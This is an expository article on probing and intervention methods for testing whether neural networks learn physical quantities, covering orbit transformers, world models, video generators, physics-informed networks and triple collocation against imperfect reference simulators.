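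The mixing has to be linear because the network adds the messages before using them. If the messages held squares, they would be (9, 1) and (1, 4), and the square roots of their total would be about (3.2, 2.2), which is wrong. Cranmer and colleagues sketch the general argument. Let g be the step that turns the summed message into the net force on a given particle. If the network is right for one neighbour and for several, then

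g(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(e₁) + g(e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are messages and f₁ and f₂ the corresponding forces. This makes g linear. If a message also has as many components as the force, g is normally reversible, and the message is a linear function of the force.

The fair comparison is therefore a linear fit. Cranmer and colleagues took the message components that varied most, two in 2D simulations and three in 3D, and fitted each one as a weighted sum of the true force's components. The table gives the results for three of their designs, along with each design's error in predicting accelerations on new simulations.

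| Message design | Springs in 2D: R² with force | Springs: prediction error | Charges in 3D: R² with force | Charges: prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.013 | 1.2 |
| As many components as the force | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 100 components, with a penalty on their size | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.94 |

For the springs, the three designs predict almost equally well, but the match with the true force ranges from almost nothing to perfect. With 100 components, the network can spread the force across many of them and also carry other signals. A low R² here doesn't show that the force is absent, because the fit used only two or three components and a probe on all 100 might have found it.

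The size penalty pushes unneeded components towards zero, which is useful when the number required to represent the force is unknown. Cranmer and colleagues say it gave the highest correlations, but it failed completely on the charges, even though the network trained with it had the lowest prediction error of the three. Restricting the number of components was more reliable, with an R² of at least 0.947 in all eight simulations they tabulate.

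They then used *symbolic regression*, a search through possible formulas for one that is both short and accurate, to describe the messages. For the two-dimensional springs it found, after rounding,

message ≈ (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis and r is the total distance. The message is zero at r = 1, the length at which the simulated spring exerts no force. The weights 0.60 and 1.36 are the network's own mixing of the two directions, and another training run could produce different ones.

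For gravity in three dimensions, the formula contained the mass of the pulling particle but not the mass of the particle being pulled. The simulated force depends on both, but the network predicts acceleration, and the pulled particle's mass cancels out of that. This message is therefore better described as force per unit mass. Comparing it with the force itself would produce an error that grows with the pulled particle's mass.

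A formula can also be tested outside the range of the training data. Cranmer and colleagues did this with a dark matter simulation. They trained a network to predict the density around each clump of matter from its neighbours, withholding the densest fifth of the clumps, and then extracted a formula from the network. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the withheld clumps, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. There is no true formula to compare it with, but a formula that had merely fitted quirks of the training data would probably have done worse.

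### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a general-purpose network, which has no built-in variable for force, would learn Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. On unseen systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999.

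Predicting orbits doesn't require calculating forces. Kepler did it from geometry, using ellipses with the Sun at one focus, decades before Newton explained why orbits have that shape. A network could do something similar and predict positions as accurately as one that calculates forces.

Vafa and colleagues looked for the Newtonian quantities by *fine-tuning* the network, which means continuing to train all of it on a new task. They reasoned that a network that already represents masses, relative positions and velocities should need only a few examples to learn any simple function of them. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 points on orbits labelled using a different random linear function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in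 similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to output gravitational force. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on eight orbits, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. A simple method that was given the true state and averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points did well, so the labels were sufficient.

A larger test used about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to the predicted size of the force. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the regression produced five different formulas, three of which don't include r. With predictions from a model that had the true state, it produced the correct law every time.

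Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas look more like the output of a search that found no pattern in bad predictions. One is cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which is practically constant if m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulation, because m₁ then never exceeds 0.001. Another contains sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which varies almost at random for masses that small. The formulas are still evidence that the fine-tuned network hadn't learned Newton's law, but they don't show that it had learned five other laws.

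A further objection is that a planet's mass is hard to infer from the data. A light planet follows the same path whatever its mass, and the star's movement, which does depend on the planet's mass, is usually smaller than the precision of the recorded positions. The comparison model received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where both masses can be inferred from the paths. The new formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which the force at least weakens with distance. But doubling the distance should always divide the force by four, and this formula divides it by 2.7 between distances 1 and 2 and by about 22,000 between 10 and 20.

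### Did the test damage the network?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning overwrites what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen and fitted a linear probe to its activations, using the same probe weights at every time step. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

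| Method | Average percentage error | r with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Non-linear probe on the frozen network | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The fully fine-tuned network's forces for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true forces, so they pointed roughly the wrong way. The frozen probe did well for most of the solar system, but its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4, and its forces for Uranus were off by about 70%.

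Internò and colleagues also compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The activations in the deeper layers had changed almost completely. Among the most altered units, the best correlation with a planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass didn't change. They call this erasure, which overstates a drop of 0.15. They argue that because the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, the network could reduce its error with shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

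This may well explain the poor forces in the solar-system test. It doesn't explain the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different star masses.

Damage to the network can't explain the whole gap in the table either. Fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, including the one the linear probe reads, yet r falls from 0.91 to 0.65. Some of that loss must have another cause, such as the choice of layer or the training data. The frozen probe appears to have been trained on 10,000 examples drawn from the full range of the original training data, which would be an advantage over any method trained on only one star mass. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues selected for the solar system and twice the highest they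 tried. A higher rate changes the weights faster and is more likely to damage the network.

The evidence that the frozen network contains Newton's law is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a best formula of 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. In the simplest formula listed, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. The layer to probe was also chosen by its score on the 50 test sets, so 0.91 is probably a little too high.

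### The same dispute in fluids

Internò and colleagues also ran the frozen probe on networks that predict simulated fluids, to look for the fluid's total internal energy. For a turbulent layer of gas, the best network's probe reached r = 0.83 on nine cooling rates absent from training. Symbolic regression gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, compared with the true factor of 1.5.

Pressure is one of the network's inputs, and multiplying it by 1.5 and summing over the grid gives the current energy exactly, without the network. The linear probe on raw inputs scored only r = 0.32, but it had a separate weight for every input at every grid point, so it could easily have overfit the small number of simulations. The probe on the network used the same few weights at every point. A raw-input probe with shared weights would have been the fair baseline, and it would probably have done better than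 the network.

In a simulated red supergiant star, the recovered formula had an extra term, 0.42 times the density times the square of the outward speed. This term looks more like an error in the probe than a valid correction, because internal energy excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion. Internò and colleagues treat it as a valid correction for the energy of moving gas and point out that its units are right. But their search heavily penalised formulas with the wrong units, so having the right units is not evidence that the term is valid.

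Their supernova result is more convincing. All the networks predicted the explosion badly, and the frozen probe had an error of 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18%, although the original training had apparently taught it very little about the energy. A good score after fine-tuning can therefore come from the fine-tuning labels alone.

The remedy is to fine-tune a randomly initialised network on the same labels and compare its score with the pretrained network's. Vafa and colleagues did this for Othello, testing whether a network treats different move sequences alike when they lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.703 with pretraining on millions of games and 0.708 without it.

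### What would settle it

Both methods should learn from the same labelled orbits, covering the full range of star masses, and the researchers should choose the layer and the fine-tuning rate on separate data. The comparison also needs an untrained transformer as a control, because the force is a fairly simple function of position and a linear probe on a large random network might approximate it too. The orbit controls of Internò and colleagues don't include one.

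If the untrained network scores much lower than the trained one and gentle fine-tuning on varied data then recovers the inverse-square law, Internò and colleagues are right about the damage. If fine-tuning still fails while the frozen probe succeeds, both groups are right about different things, because the force is readable from the network but the network doesn't use it when learning a new task. Vafa and colleagues anticipate this possibility. They note that many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and that an ordinary probe can't show which of them the network uses.

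The answer may also depend on how the network was trained. According to Internò and colleagues, the transformers in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) did learn Newton's mechanics once the researchers made them predict continuous positions, added noise and limited how far back they could look. The limit on history is a plausible cause, because a network can fit an ellipse to a long record but would be more likely to learn to compute the acceleration if it had only the last few positions.

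### Readable positions and poor plans

A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state of an environment, often so that a robot or a game character can plan with it. LeWorldModel, introduced earlier for its probe scores, turns each picture of a simulated scene into 192 numbers and predicts the next 192 from these and an action. To plan, a search program tries sequences of actions inside the model, looking for those whose final 192 numbers have the smallest squared distance from the numbers for a picture of the goal.

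In a task called TwoRoom, a dot has to pass through a door to reach a target in the next room. Maes and colleagues probed their model and two competing models, PLDM and DINO-WM, for the dot's position.

| Model | Linear probe: squared error | Linear probe: r | Non-linear probe: squared error | Non-linear probe: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.008 | 0.996 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| PLDM | 0.008 | 0.996 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
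| DINO-WM | 0.488 | 0.824 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

LeWorldModel scores as well as PLDM and clearly better than DINO-WM on the linear probe, but both of the other models reached the target more often. Position is almost the only quantity that matters in this task, so the gap is not due to some other important quantity that the probes left out.

A probe can ignore any of the 192 numbers that have nothing to do with position, but the planner's distance counts them all. Suppose one number, p, gives the position and another, q, gives something irrelevant. The goal has p = 10 and q = 0. A plan that ends exactly on target with q = 3 has a squared distance of 9. A plan that stops two units short with q = 0 has a squared distance of 4, so the planner chooses the second plan even though it misses the target.

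Something like this may have happened in TwoRoom. Training pushes LeWorldModel's numbers to vary in all 192 directions, although the scene has little more than the dot's two coordinates to represent. Maes and colleagues suggest that this mismatch leaves the internal states less well structured. They also mention the planning procedure and errors in predicting the next state as possible causes. The probes can't tell these causes apart because they read states computed from real pictures, not states the model predicted.

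The search method alone can greatly change a model's success rate. When pushing a T-shaped block, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials with the standard search, 84% with one form of gradient descent and 26% with a simpler form. Its internal states, and therefore its probe scores, were the same each time. With the standard search, DINO-WM succeeded slightly less often than LeWorldModel (92% of trials), although a linear probe recovered the block's angle better from DINO-WM (r = 0.979) than from LeWorldModel (r = 0.902).

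A probe can also find a quantity that the input doesn't contain. In a robot-arm task, a linear probe on DINO-WM predicted the arm's joint speeds with r = 0.763, even though the model's image network processes one still picture at a time. Maes and colleagues attribute this to the network's training on a large collection of images. A more likely reason is that a script moved the arm in similar ways each time, so its pose was correlated with its speed. If so, the score would drop for an arm that moved in unfamiliar ways.

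### Surprise at impossible events

Another test measures the gap between the model's prediction and what happens next, without using probes. Researchers call this gap *surprise*, after experiments in which infants look longer at impossible events. If a model's predictions reflect the continuity of motion, surprise should rise sharply when an object suddenly appears somewhere else.

Maes and colleagues moved objects to random positions mid-run and, in separate runs, changed an object's colour. The colour change is a useful control because it is also sudden and visible but doesn't break the continuity of motion. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments, while its smaller rise after the colour changes was not significant. In TwoRoom and the block-pushing task, the two comparison models' surprise rose after both kinds of change, so it could reflect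 any unexpected change in the picture.

With the robot arm, DINO-WM's surprise didn't rise significantly when the cube jumped to a new place, even though a linear probe could read the cube's position from the model with r = 0.991. One possible reason is that DINO-WM describes each picture with about 200 times as many pieces of information as LeWorldModel, so an error about one small cube may barely change the average. Measuring surprise only in the part of the picture around the cube would test this explanation.

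## Testing whether the model uses the quantity

Explaining a forecast by saying "the river is high because the soil is full" implies that the network would have predicted less flow if the soil had held less water. A probe can detect information about soil water in the network's hidden state, but it can't test this implication because it reads the state without changing it.

The stored water may be represented in a part of the network that does not affect the output. A probe could read it perfectly there, yet setting it to zero would leave every forecast unchanged. Li and colleagues, in their paper on world models, see this as a practical danger. When a network has many hidden values, some weighted sum of them will probably match some simple feature of the world, whether or not later layers use it. LeWorldModel, for example, had near-perfect probe scores for position but was not the best planner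 in TwoRoom.

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, a researcher has to change that quantity inside the network. Researchers did this with the neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviews. The network wrote positive reviews when they fixed the neuron at one and negative reviews when they fixed it at zero, so it was using the neuron. A physical quantity allows a stricter test, because a simulator gives the size and timing of the correct response as well as its direction.

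### Adding 10 mm to the bucket

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the unit or direction that carries the quantity.
2. Change it once, by a known physical amount, and let the network run on with the same weather as before.
3. Record how much the output changes on each following day.
4. Make the same change in the simulator.
5. Compare the two responses in sign, size and timing.

In a bucket with k = 0.1, adding 10 mm of water at the end of a day raises the next day's flow by 1 mm. That leaves 9 mm of the added water, so the flow rises by 0.9 mm on the second day, 0.81 mm on the third, and in general

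extra flow on day j = 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^(j−1)

The extra flow totals 10 mm, because this bucket loses water only to the river. Its response is the same in any weather. In a simulator whose soil overflows when full, the response depends on how wet the soil already is, so both runs have to start from the right state. *Interphyre*, a simulator described in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), does this by saving the complete physical state mid-run and restoring it into two branches, then changing only one. The branches share the same past, so the change must cause any later difference.

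The table shows four ways in which a network could fall short of the simulator. All values are changes in flow, in millimetres.

| Response | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Total over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 10 |
| Network: too small | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Network: fades too fast | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Network: no response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
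| Network: wrong sign | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.19 | −5 |

A response that is too small is a partial success. The network may hold a second copy of the store that the edit missed, or it may rely partly on other information, such as recent rain. If the response fades too fast, the output step uses the edited store, but the network probably computes the next day's store from other units that still hold the old value. If there is no response, either the network doesn't use the quantity or the edit was in the wrong place. A response with the wrong sign contradicts the explanation, however large it is.

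Timing is especially informative for snow. Adding 10 mm of snow during a January frost should not change the predicted flow until the thaw. If the flow rises the next day, the edited unit probably represents wetness in general rather than snow.

The right direction for the edit can differ from the direction the probe reads. Suppose one unit holds S + q and another holds q, where q is a seasonal signal. The probe recovers S by subtracting the second unit from the first. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 10 adds 5 to the first unit and subtracts 5 from the second, which also changes the seasonal signal. Actually adding 10 mm of water would add 10 to the first unit and leave the second unchanged. To find the right edit, a researcher can run the network with the original rainfall and again with 10 mm more, then subtract the first run's hidden state from the second's.

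### A single edit to a moving object

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) used nearly this procedure on a simulated world where two round objects move and collide. Their network has 192 hidden values. They changed one component of one object's velocity, reran the simulator from the changed state, and edited the network's hidden state to match. The network then predicted the next twelve steps without new observations or further edits.

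To find the directions for the edit, they subtracted the hidden states in 1,024 pairs of runs that differed only in such a velocity change. They kept the few directions that accounted for most of the differences and fitted a linear formula that turns a requested velocity change into an edit. They also checked that the network predicted the right motion when its input showed the changed velocity directly. Otherwise, an edit could have failed simply because the network couldn't predict the motion correctly.

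Edits along one or two directions failed, but edits along four worked. Liu and Chen then trained three new networks and scored each one separately on runs with and without collisions. The share of test cases that met all the criteria ranged from 71% to 100%. Liu and Chen had decided in advance that at least two of the three networks had to pass on both kinds of run, and exactly two did. Random edits of the same size passed on none of the three.

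Liu and Chen's attempt to edit position shows why such controls matter. The edited networks met the accuracy criterion every time, but so did networks with a random edit or no edit. Edits aimed at the wrong object were not clearly worse either, so they don't count the position result as evidence.

The velocity result is also limited because the networks' training data included runs with sudden velocity changes, which probably made the networks easier to steer. The four directions are also not where the network stores velocity. Liu and Chen estimate that about 97% or more of the edit's effect had spread to the rest of the hidden state after one step. They describe the four directions as a way into the network's dynamics and don't give any of them a physical name.

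### Removing position from a video generator

*RigidBench* intervenes on a much larger network, the video generator Wan 2.2. The benchmark compares generated videos with a simulator's continuation of the same first frame, in scenes where everyday objects fall, bounce, roll and collide. Among eight video generators, the more closely a generator's frames resembled the simulator's, the larger its errors in the objects' three-dimensional paths tended to be (r = 0.89). Wan had the most similar frames but ranked sixth for path accuracy.

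The simulator also records each object's position, orientation, velocity and contacts in every frame, and the researchers used these records to search inside Wan. Wan is a diffusion model, which learned to produce video by removing noise from noisy examples. The researchers gave it simulated videos at five noise levels and recorded its hidden state after each of its 30 processing blocks. They used the simulator's object outlines to find which parts of the picture belonged to each object, then averaged the hidden values over those parts to get 3,072 numbers per object for each short time slot.

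They then trained a linear and a non-linear probe for every combination of block and noise level, using 4,000 videos for training and another 500 for testing. The table gives average test scores. The contact score is the chance that the probe ranks a case with contact above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Network | Position, linear (R²) | Position, non-linear (R²) | Contact, linear | Contact, non-linear |
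|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.388 | 0.769 | 0.696 | 0.766 |
| Wan | 0.709 | 0.878 | 0.799 | 0.816 |
| Wan, trained further on simulated videos | 0.785 | 0.924 | 0.837 | 0.864 |
| Wan, probe trained on shuffled labels | −0.006 | −0.003 | 0.506 | 0.515 |

The probes scored close to chance on shuffled labels, so they did not succeed by fitting arbitrary labels. The untrained network is a more revealing control, because a non-linear probe recovers position from it better than a linear probe does from Wan. The layout of the picture already contains much of the information about position, so the linear scores show the effect of training more clearly than the non-linear ones.

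Velocity was much harder to read. The linear probe's average R² was about −15, far worse than guessing the mean, and the best non-linear probe reached only 0.278. An R² of −15 suggests an unstable fit, so it isn't good evidence that Wan lacks velocity information.

To test whether Wan uses position, the researchers removed it from the hidden state. They fitted a linear regression for position, deleted the directions it used, fitted another regression to what remained, and repeated this until a new regression could explain less than 5% of the variance or they reached 30 rounds. If the columns of B are the deleted directions, the edited state is

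h̃ = h − BBᵀh

This removed between 23 and 50 of the 3,072 directions. One control removed the same number of random directions. Another removed the same amount of variance from the directions in which the hidden state varies most. The researchers ran each version on 100 videos and measured the increase in Wan's training loss, which is its error in predicting how to remove the noise.

| What they removed | Increase in loss |
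|---|---|
| Position directions | 0.602 |
| Equal variance from the most variable directions | 0.023 |
| Equal number of random directions | 0.012 |

The position directions had the largest effect in all 100 videos, and their average effect was 26 times that of the stricter control. This is strong evidence that Wan needs something in those directions to remove noise.

The increase in loss is weaker evidence that Wan uses the positions of objects. The researchers applied the edit to the whole picture, including the background, and the directions may also tell Wan which part of the picture it is processing. Losing that information would make Wan worse at denoising even a still scene. An increase in loss also has no physical sign or size to compare with the simulator's. A test closer to the bucket test would shift one object's encoded position by 10 cm and check whether the object moves 10 cm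 in the video.

### Perturbing the layers of a physics-informed network

Physics-informed networks are trained with a penalty for violating an equation. Some represent the solution of a single differential equation, taking a place and a time as input and returning a quantity such as a fluid's speed there. A low penalty doesn't show that any part of the network corresponds to a term in the equation.

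*A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* describes a tool that looks for such parts. The researchers tested it on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which a steep front forms:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

The network had seven hidden layers, numbered 0 to 6, and had trained on times from 0 to 1. The researchers multiplied all the weights in one layer at a time by a number slightly above 1 and measured how much each of seven physical quantities changed, including the fluid's speed u, its gradients and a quantity that should respond to the viscosity ν. They linked each quantity to the layer that affected it most, and repeated this 100 times with different random multipliers. Then they ran the test again on other time windows.

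| Time window | Prediction error | Quantities linked to the same layer as before | Average layer number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3.9% | – | 5.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5.4% | 2 of 7 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.9% | 2 of 7 | 2.4 |
| 1 to 2 | 31.8% | 1 of 7 | 2.3 |

The researchers stress that the links change before the predictions become much worse. But most of the change in the links occurs between the first two rows, which are both inside the training range, so the links seem to depend on where one measures them even when the network is not extrapolating. Many links were also weak to begin with. For example, the layer linked to the spatial gradient had the largest effect in only 23 of the 100 repeats, so a small change could easily make another layer's effect the largest.

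Viscosity had the most consistent link: it was linked to the same layer in 69 of 100 repeats, but the response usually had the wrong sign. The researchers conclude that high sensitivity alone doesn't establish a physically valid link. The network had trained on a single viscosity, so training didn't require an internal part that could raise or lower viscosity.

A second test, on a weight oscillating on a spring, has a similar problem. The researchers report that the links for mass and damping collapse onto one layer outside the training range, but their results show the two sharing a layer inside that range as well. Doubling the mass, damping and spring stiffness together doesn't change the motion, so the motion alone can't determine the three separately. Both tests used a single trained network.

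### A strong response without a correct answer

Chakraborty and Chen (2026), in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, edited the input instead of the hidden state. They studied *neural operators*, networks that turn one physical field into another. Theirs predicted the next 20 frames of measured air or water speeds around a wing section from the previous 20. They replaced the changing speeds with their average over time in the tenth of the area where the flow fluctuated most and, as a control, in random areas of equal size.

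All four networks responded more strongly to the targeted edit, in all 23 experiments. But Chakraborty and Chen write that responding to an edit doesn't by itself show that a network's behaviour is physically correct. The targeted areas contained more fluctuation energy, so the edit removed more of it, and even a network that only copied its input forward would have responded more strongly. The edited flows have artificial edges and don't satisfy the equations of fluid motion, so there is no correct future flow to compare the predictions with.

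In their results, ranking the networks by sensitivity would have put the least accurate one first. That network, Transolver, had the largest difference between its responses to targeted and random edits, but it also had the largest errors in both speed and fluctuation energy.

Chakraborty and Chen suggest matching the energy that the edits remove, smoothing the edges, and using a solver to generate the altered flows. The solver would supply the missing reference, as the bucket does for stored water.

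### How an edit can mislead

An edit can push a network into a state that no real input produces, and the output may then change just because the network is malfunctioning. If the store in a dry catchment has never exceeded 90 mm, setting it to 150 mm shows little about how the network makes normal forecasts. Keeping edits within the observed range avoids this problem, for example by copying the store's component from another day with similar weather. Random edits of the same size show how much damage any such disturbance does.

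*RigidBench* may have a weakness in its edit, which sets the removed directions to zero instead of to their average. If Wan's hidden states normally lie far from zero along the position directions, the edit moves all of them a long way. The controls match the number of directions or the variance, and neither accounts for this shift. Replacing the position component with its average would account for it.

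Staying within the observed range also has a drawback, because quantities that always occur together in real data remain hard to separate. Li and colleagues argue that establishing causality can require states that real inputs don't produce. It makes sense to test within the range first and report results from outside it separately.

A *dose-response curve* helps show where the edit stops being reliable. Adding 5, 10 and 20 mm to the bucket should raise the next day's flow by 0.5, 1 and 2 mm, and removing 10 mm should lower it by 1 mm. If the network's predicted flow follows this line up to 10 mm and then departs from it while the simulator's doesn't, the larger edits are probably unreliable.

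A curve of effect against edit strength is uninformative if the network's design fixes its shape. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in physics-informed networks and removed them with adjustable strength. They edited the last hidden layer, and the output is a weighted sum of that layer's values, so doubling the strength must double the effect, whatever the feature means. They report that removing a feature affects a smaller area than removing a component found by either of two standard methods. But in a network with one output, the effect at each point is the feature's activation there times a constant, and the autoencoder's training favours features that are active in few places, which could explain the smaller area. Editing an earlier layer would be a more demanding test.

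Removing one direction can also leave copies of the information elsewhere. Suppose two units both hold S and the network predicts a flow of 0.05 times their sum. Adding 10 mm to one unit raises the flow by only 0.5 mm, as in the table's partial response, and the dose-response curve is a straight line with half the correct slope. Editing both units restores the full 1 mm. The repeated regressions in *RigidBench* address this problem for copies that a linear probe can find, but what remains should be checked with a non-linear probe. Li and colleagues add that several layers of a transformer may read and rewrite the same quantity, so an effective edit may have to change all of those layers. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a quantity. Liu and Chen would have missed the effect they found with four directions if they had stopped at two.

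Correlated quantities are the hardest problem, because an edit meant to change stored water, for example, can also change the model's representation of temperature or season. Editing the correlated quantity by the same amount and comparing the responses is a better control than editing in a random direction, which rarely lines up with that quantity. Probes for temperature and season can also show whether the edit to stored water changed them.

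Within one catchment, even a perfect response can't show whether the unit holds the store or the flow, because the two are proportional. As with correlations, comparing catchments that drain at different rates can. If the unit holds the store, the same edit should raise the next day's flow by 1 mm where k is 0.1 and by 0.5 mm where k is 0.05. If it holds the flow, the initial rise should be the same in both and then fade at different speeds.

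## When the simulator is wrong or has no variable to compare

At the end of a dry summer, a river network's signal might convert to 60 mm of stored water while the simulator holds 100 mm. The network may be wrong, the simulator may keep too much water in the ground, or the researcher may have matched the two incorrectly, for example by comparing different soil depths. The gap is 40 mm in each case, so its size doesn't show where the error lies.

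The network and the simulator can also agree when both are wrong. If they receive the same rain record and it misses many summer storms, both may put soil water at 60 mm when the ground holds 90 mm.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect reference

Suppose the simulator's store has a correlation of 0.8 with the true store, and its errors are unrelated to the network's. The truth is then all that the two have in common, so

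r(network, simulator) = ρ(network) × ρ(simulator)

where ρ is a source's correlation with the truth. A network that holds exactly the right amount of water every day scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A network whose signal has a correlation of 0.9 with the truth scores 0.72. A pass mark of 0.85 would reject both.

A score of 0.95 against this simulator would be suspicious, because the network could reach it only by sharing some of the simulator's errors. The network's correlation with the truth could then be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.95. Shared errors can even produce a high score when both sources are mediocre. If the network and the simulator each have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the score is 0.82, slightly higher than either one's correlation with the truth. It would be 0.64 if their errors were uncorrelated.

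A researcher who knew the simulator's 0.8 could divide the 0.72 by it to get the network's 0.9, but computing the 0.8 directly requires knowing the truth.

### Three estimates instead of two

A third independent estimate of the same quantity makes it possible to work out the average squared error of each estimate. *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors* (2019) shows why two are not enough. When two unbiased estimates have independent errors, their average squared difference is the sum of their average squared errors. If that sum is 100 mm², the average squared errors could be 50 mm² each, or 90 mm² and 10 mm².

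Three estimates give three differences. Suppose they are 100 mm² for A and B, 130 for A and C, and 50 for B and C. The only solution is 90 for A, 10 for B and 40 for C. The paper demonstrates this on a photograph, treating each pixel's value as the truth and recovering the errors of three noisy copies.

Hydrologists and oceanographers use a version called *triple collocation*, which Stoffelen introduced for ocean winds in 1998. It also allows the estimates to have different scales. McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, write each estimate as

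Xᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢt + εᵢ

where t is the truth, αᵢ an offset, βᵢ a scale and εᵢ a random error. They assume that the errors are uncorrelated with one another and with the truth. The covariance of two different estimates is then βᵢβⱼσₜ², where σₜ² is the variance of the truth, and the errors drop out. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the product rule again, once for each pair:

r₁₂ = ρ₁ρ₂, r₁₃ = ρ₁ρ₃, r₂₃ = ρ₂ρ₃

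Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only ρ₁:

ρ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose a network's soil water has a correlation of 0.8 with a simulator and 0.7 with a satellite product, and the simulator and the satellite product have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The last column of the table uses an assumed standard deviation of 20 mm for each series.

| Source | Squared correlation with the truth | Correlation with the truth | Typical random error |
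|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.6 = 0.93 | 0.97 | 5 mm |
| Simulator | 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.69 | 0.83 | 11 mm |
| Satellite | 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.53 | 0.72 | 14 mm |

The network agrees with the satellite data better than the simulator does, which is evidence that the network is more accurate than the simulator it was supposed to be checked against.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If the network's correlation with the satellite were 0.6 instead of 0.7, its estimated correlation with the truth would fall from 0.97 to 0.89. At 0.8 it would be 1.03, which is impossible and means that the sample is too small or an assumption is false. McColl and colleagues cite a recommended sample of about 500 triplets, and their wind data had more than 32,000. If soil water varies as slowly as in the earlier example, with about 7 independent values a year, one catchment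 would need nearly 70 years to supply 500. Pooling catchments adds independent triplets only to the extent that their weather differs.

As with any correlation, constant errors also don't affect the result, so a simulator with 40 mm too much water every day gets the same estimate as one with the right amount.

### When the sources share their errors

The assumption of independent errors is the weak point. McColl and colleagues in effect tested it by applying the method to ocean winds from buoys, a weather forecast and a satellite radar three times, with a different radar product each time. The estimates for the buoys and the forecast should have stayed the same, but they changed by more than sampling error could explain. The researchers attribute this to subtle violations of the assumptions or to inaccurate corrections for the different areas that the sources cover. The method probably does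 worse on soil moisture, since wind fits the assumptions more closely.

Some sources are unsuitable because they are not independent of the others in the comparison. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) applies triple collocation to winds that a deep-learning method derives from satellite images, with weather balloons and an operational satellite wind product as the other two sources. The researchers left out the ERA5 reanalysis because it already uses both of those, so its apparent error would shrink towards zero. SMAP Level 4 is similarly doubtful as a third source for soil water because it depends partly on a land-surface model.

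A probe trained on the simulator's values breaks the assumption most directly. Many of a simulator's errors follow from the weather. If it evaporates too little water in every hot spell, for example, a probe can learn to reproduce that error from the network's hidden state. Suppose the simulator has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth and the satellite has 0.75, so their correlation with each other is 0.6. Suppose also that the probe copies the simulator closely, with a correlation of 0.95 with it and 0.6 with the satellite.

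| Source | Real correlation with the truth | Triple collocation's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the network | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Simulator | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Satellite | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The calculation counts the error that the probe and the simulator share as part of the truth, and counts its absence from the satellite data as satellite error. The British soil-moisture probes have this problem because Lees and colleagues fitted each probe to the product they compared it with.

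A named variable or a single unit avoids the problem, as long as the researcher did not choose the unit for its match with the simulator. A probe trained on soil sensors can also work if the sensors are not one of the other two sources. Even then, the network and the simulator should use different rain records. A fourth source lets the researcher test the assumptions, because four sources have six pairwise correlations but only four unknown correlations with the truth.

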